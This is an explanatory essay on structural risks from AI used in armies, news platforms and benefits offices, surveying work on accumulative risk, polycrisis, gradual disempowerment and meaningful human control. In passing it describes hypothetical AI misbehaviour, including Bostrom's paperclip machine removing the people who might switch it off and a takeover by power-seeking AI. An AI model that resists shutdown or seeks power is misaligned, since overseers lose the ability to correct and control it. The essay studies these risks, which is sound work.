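# Structural risks from AI embedded in military, information and administrative systems, and how to govern them beyond human oversight

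## What structural risk means and how AI becomes embedded

Armies, news platforms and government offices rely on artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing part of their routine work. Software searches surveillance footage for possible targets, ranks the posts and articles that people see, and scores applications for welfare or visas. Most discussion of the dangers concerns people using a system to do harm or systems malfunctioning. Structural risk, by contrast, arises from how a technology changes incentives, power and institutions, and from how these in turn shape the technology. It can lead to harm even when nobody misuses a system and every system works as intended.

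Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought the idea of structural risk into the debate about AI with a short article on Lawfare, a US website on law and national security. Both were political scientists working with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford at the time.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Accordingly, governments try to prevent misuse by restricting access or punishing culprits, and engineers try to prevent accidents by making systems more robust and easier to interpret. Each remedy assumes that changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the chance of harm,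 but Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations it would barely change the risk. They compared the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Armies depended on trains to mobilise, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped bring about a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty, even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways contributed, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

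In their account, taking a structural perspective means examining both how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment affects the decisions people make about AI.

Nuclear deterrence illustrates how AI could change the environment in which states act. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could still retaliate after a first strike. AI that analyzes large amounts of sensor data might let a rival find missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A state that fears for its arsenal then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is. They also listed less dramatic effects of the same type, including monopolies, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy.

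Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the effect of the environment on AI with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit.

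*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, confirms that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but adds that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Its own software did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone, on which her account was streaming a television show. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division, and managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars.

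The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quoted the agency's chair, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions". The structural reading therefore still holds after the corrections, although the clearest pressure in the NTSB's account is the wish to put more cars on the road with fewer people in each.

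In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about the organisations that build AI. Their title refers to how a group gets used to breaking its own safety standards when nothing bad follows. They compare AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX, and argue that the same mechanisms are at work. This is an argument by analogy, and they themselves place AI in the period before any disaster.

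Regulators and courts can change such pressures within a country, but nobody has the authority to change them between countries, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered the international problem harder. They cited Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

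### Kilian's three categories

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, turned these questions into a classification with three parts.

An antecedent structural cause is a social condition that comes before an AI hazard and helps to produce it. Kilian gives the example of software developers' custom of publishing their work openly. Once a company releases a powerful model in full, bad actors can strip out its safeguards with basic retraining, and a government can build it into a defence system without knowing its flaws.

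An antecedent AI system cause is one in which the technology changes society. Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which may gradually shift users' preferences towards more extreme content and make those preferences easier to predict. Kilian describes this effect as widely believed, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

The remaining category is the deleterious, or harmful, feedback loop. A feedback loop is a process whose results alter its own causes. Reinforcing loops speed up a change, and corrective loops slow it down. Kilian's main example is the race to develop AI. Companies release systems early to stay ahead of one another, and may cut corners on safety. Governments see a security interest and invest public money, which intensifies the commercial race. Distrust between the United States and China intensifies it further. US restrictions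 on advanced chips gave rise to a black market and led China to speed up its own chip production.

The boundaries are loose, and Kilian admits that sorting causes in this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". The loops matter most for what follows, because arguments about accumulative risk (many lesser harms wear down a society's capacity to cope) and gradual disempowerment (people slowly lose influence as AI replaces the work that institutions needed them for) depend on them. Kilian also proposes policies aimed at institutions that can adapt while such loops are running.

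### How a tool becomes embedded

An AI system becomes embedded when an organisation uses it routinely and other work comes to depend on it. Kilian describes how businesses and governments, which have good reasons to adopt the latest systems, hand over mental work for efficiency and give up a little control each time. An imaginary benefits office illustrates how far this can go without anyone choosing the end result.

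The office buys a tool that scores each claim by how likely it is to contain an error. At first the score is only advice. Caseworkers still read every file before looking at the score.

The tool is useful, and the office adjusts to it. Caseworkers get through more files, so managers raise the daily target to one that nobody can reach without the score. The next budget is based on the new pace. When two experienced investigators retire, the office does not replace them.

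Older skills and channels then lapse. New caseworkers start from the score and never learn to judge a file without it. The office drops its random checks, which found few errors for the hours they took, and closes the telephone line on which claimants used to explain odd-looking payments. Each step is reasonable on its own, but after a few years the office could return to its old methods only by hiring and training people to replace the skills it has lost. Researchers call this lock-in, meaning that a system has become so hard to leave that it stays in use even when it serves people badly.

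By this time the tool's outputs have also become its inputs. Suppose the office serves two districts, North and South, and 5 per cent of claims in each contain an error. By accident, the tool starts by sending 80 of every 100 checks to North and 20 to South. On average, investigators will find four errors in North for every one in South. If the vendor retrains the tool to allocate checks in proportion to those counts, it will again send 80 to North, and the next year's records will look the same. The initial mistake never corrects itself, and each year adds data that seem to confirm it. If the tool gives the district with more recorded errors more than a proportional share of checks, the gap widens.

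A clerk who divided errors by checks would find the same 5 per cent error rate in both places. Random checks would also show this and act as a corrective loop, but the office gave them up to save time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the general form as a loop that runs from data to a model, to a software agent, to an action, and back to new data. Kilian expects something similar in intelligence work. An AI system picks out patterns, analysts study them, and their conclusions go back into the same process. In time it could become hard to tell whether the government or the system is setting the priorities.

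Human supervision tends to loosen as AI becomes embedded, and some organisations already plan for this. Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that having a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected this to relax. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build confidence first and then "incrementally release the human". A defence-surveillance case was unusual because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

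An office could go through much of the same process with a spreadsheet that applies a fixed scoring rule, as staff came to rely on it and their skills faded. Unlike the spreadsheet, adaptive AI can also learn from skewed records, because its behaviour changes through learning, updates or new data after an organisation has begun to rely on it. These changes also make it harder to check. The test that the office ran before buying the tool describes a version no longer in use, and experienced staff cannot reliably learn which cases it gets wrong, since those cases may change with every update. The difference from ordinary software is a matter of degree. Many AI models stay the same between updates, and people adapt to fixed technology too, as in 1914, when governments had to plan around railway timetables.

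### Human oversight and automation bias

The usual safeguard is human oversight, meaning that people approve, monitor or can override what an AI system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model.

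Oversight takes three main forms. A person may approve each decision before it takes effect, which is the strict sense of "in the loop". A person may monitor a system that acts by itself and intervene when something looks wrong, which specialists call being "on the loop". Or a person may set goals and limits and then review totals, without seeing individual decisions. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, calls someone with strategic oversight but no detailed control "over the loop", and the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI list a "human-in-command" approach.

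In the benefits office, a caseworker might sign every refusal. Alternatively, the tool might issue refusals itself while a supervisor watches on a screen and can stop it. Or the director might set a maximum error rate and read a monthly summary that shows wrongly refused claimants only as a total.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate approval from monitoring by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if no decision is made, and a "switch" if the decision goes ahead. A small design choice can turn one into the other. A caseworker is a gate if the system acts only once they agree, but just a switch if it acts unless they object within a minute. A person whose signature is compulsory remains a gate even when signing has become routine. Baum and Laux therefore add that an overseer also needs the ability, information and authority to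 use their position.

One reason human overseers can fail to provide real oversight is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of this tendency. The Uber crash involved a related problem that the NTSB called automation complacency: the operator had stopped watching the road. Uber had trained its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, but the training did not prevent this complacency.

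Better technology may make the problem worse. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they must. Embedding may also slowly reduce the number of people who can check the machine independently. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently of the machine from people who form it through the machine. A caseworker who learned to read files before the tool arrived can offer an independent check, but a colleague who signs the same form may be unable to if they learned the job from the tool's scores.

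### Whether structural risk is a separate category

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) treats structural risk as a separate area from misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent), though the four overlap. It defines a harm as structural if it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. The paper leaves structural risks out of its research plan because they often call for new norms or institutions and are hard for a developer to address.

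Read strictly, the definition seems to exclude the Uber crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or soften it, so changing one person's behaviour might have been enough. Yet Dafoe, who co-authored the definition, chose this crash with Zwetsloot to illustrate structural causes. The word "structural" evidently has two uses, sometimes describing a harm that no single change would have prevented and sometimes the pressures that made an ordinary harm more likely.

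Clarke (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with Jess Whittlestone, prefers to describe structural risk in terms of pressures. It is a perspective one can take on any risk, by asking which incentives pushed even competent and well-meaning people towards harm. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how far changing them would reduce it. Clarke still found it useful to separate AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from risks that AI makes worse without being the immediate cause, such as nuclear war. In a later comment, Clarke was less sure that even this distinction helped, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and the extra vocabulary may mostly confuse people.

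In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher Krueger argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. Krueger objects that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger also thinks the real problem is fairly ordinary people who will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, rather than the villains that "misuse" suggests.

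Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the connotations are the opposite. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but feared that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when developers have incentives to be less careful. The Uber investigation suggests that one need not choose between blaming particular people or organisations and describing structural causes. The NTSB listed a distracted operator, a company without proper safety management and a lax state regulator.

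The loose usage makes the evidence hard to add up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) writes of "systemic" risks and includes people's growing dependence on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts similar harms under several headings, including inequality, competitive races and interactions among AI systems. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) treats structural risk as a distinct kind, and judges the structural risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, to be "mostly theoretical" so far. That judgement does not cover the ranking and scoring systems that platforms and public offices had built into their work years earlier.

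## The view that many small harms could add up to catastrophe

Researchers who worry about AI and catastrophe often mean existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other outcome that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. In the usual account, a single very powerful AI system causes this quickly. Some philosophers and computer scientists think less powerful systems could cause it slowly, through the kind of reinforcing loops that drive structural risk. They differ on what would finally cause the catastrophe. A weakened society might not survive a shock, several crises might worsen one another, or institutions might stop needing people.

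### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024) named the slow route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the usual account the decisive hypothesis, because in it one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. Its best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine removes the people who might switch it off and turns the world's resources, including human bodies, into paperclips.

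According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and wear down society's resilience until an event triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

The distinction matters partly because researchers have tended to treat existential risks separately from social risks such as discrimination and disinformation. Kasirzadeh cites a CNN interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider existentially serious. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, Hinton and Gebru are partly worrying about the same thing at different stages.

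Other writers have adopted the term "accumulative risk". *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and counts mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term more narrowly, to harm that develops through people's repeated everyday use of AI, and presents its scenario as an illustration, not evidence.

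Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads along connections and may grow as it spreads. For instance, a software bug in one AI model can cause failures in other systems that rely on its output. Past a certain threshold, a small further disturbance can tip the whole network into a different state. The decisive account involves a single AI system that reaches almost everything and pushes in one direction. In the accumulative account, many systems each damage one part of society, damage in one part worsens damage elsewhere, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

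### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

AI assistants and content recommendation systems manipulate people with propaganda that they adapt to each person's reactions. Each success makes the next attempt easier. Fakes have made information so unreliable that rational public debate is nearly impossible.

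Insecurity takes several forms. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People also lose the ability to check what is true, because forged documents look real and forged messages sound as if they came from friends.

Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Citizens change their behavior because someone might be watching, and they trust their governments less.

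The economy is unstable. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Rival blocs led by the United States and China use separate technologies and currencies, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.

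The remaining harm is to rights. AI systems constantly collect personal data, which invades people's privacy and discourages them from speaking freely. Profiling also singles out some groups for suspicion without good reason.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts bring down already fragile financial markets, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that they cannot cooperate to restore order. Previously minor errors in AI systems now spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

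Kasirzadeh invented the figures for a fictional scenario, not as forecasts. The scenario shows how the harms could connect, but not how much of the destruction comes from accumulated weakness rather than from the trigger. In theory, a modest shock should be enough to bring down a society that has become fragile, but the trigger here is an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

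Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can become a global one. The pandemic supports only part of this reply, because it spread everywhere but economies and supply chains largely recovered. Connections can also help a stricken region, because others can send it food, equipment and staff. The weakest step in the argument is the one from a severe collapse to a permanent one.

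To test the hypothesis, Kasirzadeh wants better monitoring of how AI harms combine, thresholds that indicate danger, early-warning signals, and computer simulations that researchers can check against historical data. Evidence that the damage would be permanent would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from comparing how long more and less interconnected societies took to recover from similar shocks. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but even if she is right, both could be unlikely.

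### Bales's polycrisis model

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a related argument into separate claims, which makes it easier to see what each one depends on. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and so cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. A threat model is a systematic study of how something could go wrong. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, compares his approach to how NASA plans a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to prepare for, without trying to prove that any of them will happen.

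He makes three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many governments, companies and other human institutions share power, and no single actor can defy the rest of the world with confidence.
- AI speeds up social and technological change, but people can still follow it and respond, if necessary with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none of them pursues a goal without limit in the way the paperclip machine does.

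Bales does not defend these assumptions in detail. They describe a world that resembles the present one, except that AI is far more capable and much more widely used. They also rule out the usual takeover story, so Bales can use the model to test whether catastrophe could begin without a takeover.

Bales's first claim, HARMS, is that AI will cause several kinds of harm. People could misuse it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and developing weapons, especially biological ones. AI systems in hospitals or power grids could fail. Automation could reduce wages and employment, and the gains from AI could go mostly to a few people and countries. To illustrate the scale, Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

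HARMS is the easiest claim to accept, since it requires only some of the listed harms to happen. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, he called AI's hacking skills rudimentary, but they have improved greatly since. He was cautious about other harms, suggesting that new kinds of work might make up for lost jobs after a difficult transition and that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results up to then.

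INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of the harms in isolation. Bales concentrates on a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others, rather than on possible interactions between particular pairs of harms. For example, hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon, or poverty might make people more receptive to disinformation.

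He describes four ways this could happen. Rising inequality pushes more people to compete for a place in the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it with support from others who feel left behind. The conflict weakens the state. Frequent emergencies can also exhaust institutions, as Covid did at its peaks, when British hospitals had little spare capacity. Wealthy people may be slow to act because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from the worst effects. And if disinformation has divided the public, people may not agree on what the problem is, let alone what to do about it.

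### How two tolerable harms can exhaust an institution

Suppose, for example, a single number measures a public agency's capacity to do its work. Capacity starts at its maximum of 100, and the agency can regain up to 4 points a year through hiring, training and repairs. If capacity falls to 40, the agency fails.

A flood of AI-written fraudulent applications lowers the agency's capacity by 3 points a year. A disinformation campaign that makes people distrust the agency's decisions also lowers it by 3 points a year. Neither does lasting damage by itself, because the agency can regain 4 points a year. When both happen at once, they take away 6 points a year, plus 1 more because distrustful applicants file more appeals just when the staff are busy with fraud. The agency then loses 7 points a year and regains 4, so its capacity falls by 3 points a year, from 100 to 40 in 20 years.

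| Case | Yearly loss | Yearly recovery | Time until the agency fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either harm alone | 3 | up to 4 | never |
| Both harms, no interaction | 6 | 4 | 30 years |
| Both harms, with interaction | 7 | 4 | 20 years |
| Both harms, with interaction, and recovery that shrinks with capacity | 7 | 4 at first, then less | 15 years |

The interaction makes the agency fail ten years sooner, but the agency would have failed without it, because two harms of 3 points already exceed a recovery of 4. So a researcher who sees an institution decline under several pressures cannot conclude from the decline alone that the pressures are making one another worse. The example still fits INTERACTION if one looks at the final result, because each harm alone leaves the agency intact and the two together destroy it.

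The table's last row adds an assumption closer to Kasirzadeh's account, in which a damaged society also becomes worse at repair. If the agency regains 4 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, each year's capacity is 1.04 times the previous year's, minus 7, and it falls just below 40 after 15 years. It now matters much more when a harm ends. With a fixed recovery of 4 points, ending either harm at any time before failure would let the agency recover. With a shrinking recovery, capacity drops below 75 in the eighth year, and from then on the agency regains less than 3 points a year. Ending one harm then no longer stops the decline, because the other still removes 3 points a year.

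Nobody has a measure that could settle whether real institutions behave like this. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. An agency that handles fraud well might be helpless against a cyberattack, so a single resilience score could mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested.

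The example also assumes that nobody reacts. If the agency noticed the decline and raised its recovery to 7 points a year, capacity would stop falling. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of corrective feedback.

### From crisis to catastrophe

Bales's remaining claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the interacting harms could cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He calls any argument about this speculative and describes three pathways. Here he allows the world to depart from his starting assumptions, because a crisis could, for instance, end the balance of power.

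On one pathway, power becomes extremely concentrated. The people and countries with the best access to AI grow richer, and surveillance and autonomous weapons help them stay in charge. Weakened institutions can no longer enforce limits such as laws against monopolies. Totalitarian states or vast companies might then control most of the world for a very long time.

On another account, people lose control without anyone taking it from them. Groups that delegate decisions to AI outcompete groups that do not, until AI makes most of the decisions that shape society. The results could be bad even if every system is highly capable. Many systems would serve the narrow interests of one company or country against the others. They might also pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, when people care about well-being. People might find it hard to step in because they had lost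 the relevant skills, or because any group that stopped using AI would fall behind its rivals.

The last pathway is the familiar scenario of a takeover by power-seeking AI. Bales argues that a takeover would be easier in a society that had already given AI a lot of control and had lost much of its ability to recognise danger and resist. He offers no new argument that AI will seek power.

The argument for INTERACTION describes states growing weaker, which is in some tension with these pathways because a totalitarian state has to be strong. Bales recognizes this and suggests that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a powerful dictatorship.

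Bales argues only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible and deserves further study. He says he has not shown that it is more likely than not. He also deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits. AI might help cyber defenders more than attackers, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and governments that use AI might become more capable. Leaving out benefits is reasonable when looking for possible failures, but it means the argument cannot establish whether the overall effect on society's capacity would be harmful.

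CATASTROPHE has the least support of the claims, mainly because an existential catastrophe has to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment, requiring that people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Bales gives reasons why concentrated power might persist, but past dictatorships have ended through revolts, lost wars and quarrels over succession. Evidence on whether AI prevents such endings would help test the claim. INTERACTION is easier to study. Researchers could compare how similar institutions cope with one AI-related harm and with several, measuring the help they get from AI as well as the damage.

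### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might involve only a slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, without any crash. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026) traces this idea to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), in which humanity goes "out with a whimper" because human reasoning can no longer compete with AI.

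Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned", which usually describes AI systems, to whole institutions. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they will remain so.
2. People keep these systems aligned through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
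3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and might even be unable to secure what they need to survive.

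The unusual part of this view is the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them. This reason is easy to overlook because no large society has ever run without human workers.

A government that depends on taxes from wages and businesses has a practical reason to keep its population healthy, educated and reasonably content. In early modern Europe, rulers who needed revenue faced demands for representation. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, the government could rely on taxes from a few companies, and citizens would have much less bargaining power if they stopped working or paying taxes.

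Security forces limit governments in a similar way. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers and police who will obey, and some may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives. With autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, the ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Law also depends on people to draft it, argue over it, judge cases and carry out the judgments, and at each point somebody can object or show mercy. If AI took over this work, laws might become too complicated for citizens, or even legislators, to understand and challenge. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state does.

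### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues support the point about taxes with a comparison to states that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments receive money from abroad and hand it out, so they have less need to tax their citizens or build up the rest of the economy. According to *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, cross-national studies since the 1970s have made a compelling case that control over natural resources helps sustain authoritarian rule. In the argument about AI, income from automated companies would have the same role as oil revenue.

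The theory has exceptions, however. al Khouri (2008) argued that wealth in Kuwait and other Gulf states promotes stability and makes repression less necessary, which can leave room for democratic practices. The uprisings that began in 2010 also resonated in many oil states. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, takes this as proof that people in those states had not simply traded their freedom for subsidised goods.

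Norway may be the most relevant exception, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Today's democracies would likewise have courts, parties and elections in place when advanced AI arrived. An oil state still needs soldiers, officials and engineers, though, so it depends on people far more than a fully automated state would. The comparison with oil states therefore gives some support to the idea that governments listen to citizens less when they do not need taxes, but it is much weaker evidence that an established democracy would stop listening.

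### Why one system may fail to correct another

People can normally use one institution to correct another. If companies treat them badly, they can vote for regulation, and if the government abuses its power, they can strike, publish what they know or take it to court. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would keep working, because each remedy depends on people having influence in some part of society, and AI could replace them in many parts at the same time. Power in one area also leads to power in others, since wealth affects politics and culture, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend.

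In a hypothetical country, a few companies have automated most freight and office work. The former employees cannot strike, so they ask parliament to raise taxes on the companies. Parliament already gets much of its revenue from these companies and fears they will move abroad. Campaigners try to win over the public, but AI produces most of what people watch, and the companies pay for much of it. Nobody has to plan this outcome, and each institution has an understandable reason not to act.

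The process could begin before AI works without people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient than people working alone but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people still do part of it. The paper presents this as a possible connection, not a measured one. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud helped write both this paper and the original argument.

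### Objections and missing evidence

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Kulveit and colleagues assert that social systems are fairly well aligned without measuring it. The essay cites a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that the majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites. Kulveit and colleagues reply in a footnote that they do not consider existing systems just or fully satisfactory, and claim only that AI threatens the alignment that exists. If social systems are less aligned than they suppose, there is less alignment to lose, but the institutions that would have to correct the problem are also weaker.

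Another objection is that people could lose their jobs but keep their influence. They might own shares in the companies that run AI, or receive an income from taxes on those companies. Either arrangement could work as long as the state protected property and collected the taxes. The two sides disagree about whether it would still do so when it no longer needed most of its citizens.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. He thinks the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group holding power, and he finds the idea more useful as a way of thinking about those two dangers. However, he considers a version with moderately misaligned AI that does not seek power worth some attention.

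Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants, all AI systems could be aligned and competition between their owners could still produce a world that hardly anyone wanted. If an aligned AI is one that serves the wishes of humanity as a whole, the systems that produced such a world would be misaligned by definition.

Davidson's point about small groups is harder to answer, and it makes the last of the six steps the most doubtful. Ordinary citizens could lose their influence while the people who own or command the AI systems keep theirs. The comparison with oil states supports this, since ruling families, parties and generals hold the power that citizens there lack. For humanity as a whole to lose control, even these people would have to become unable to change course, perhaps because any company or country that slowed down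 would lose to its rivals.

That would leave traces researchers could look for. They could study organisations whose leaders have formal authority over AI systems and check how often the leaders overrule them, whether it changes the result, and what they lose by doing so. They could also follow governments over many years to see whether public opinion has less effect on policy as wage taxes make up a smaller share of revenue. One of the research priorities Kulveit and colleagues list is finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that, even within military AI, the concept still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Until it has one, nobody can tell whether a particular army or ministry has crossed such a threshold.

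## The view that human control must be kept and strengthened

If the danger is that people gradually stop making decisions, an obvious remedy is to keep them making decisions. Its supporters mostly accept that armies and public offices will use AI. They also accept that human approval protects nobody when the person approving has no real chance to disagree. So they want rules about what overseers must understand, how much time they must have and what they must be able to stop. Many of these ideas come from the debate on weapons, where the standard is usually called "meaningful human control".

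### What makes control meaningful

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. In 2013 Moyes called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The phrase spread faster than any definition of it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

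- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank.
- Tracing: one can trace what the system does back to at least one person who had a proper moral understanding of it.

A benefits office's software can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a tool rejects every late claim. The director who approved the rule knows exactly what it does, so the tool meets the tracing condition. It fails the tracking condition because it also rejects a claimant who was late because they were in hospital, which any caseworker would see as a good reason. A machine-learning tool might take hospital stays into account, but in a way that nobody in the office understands. It would then meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition, because no person could answer for the result.

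Neither condition depends on where the person sits in the process. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the US Department of Defense to stop asking whether a human is "in the loop", because the answer depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead.

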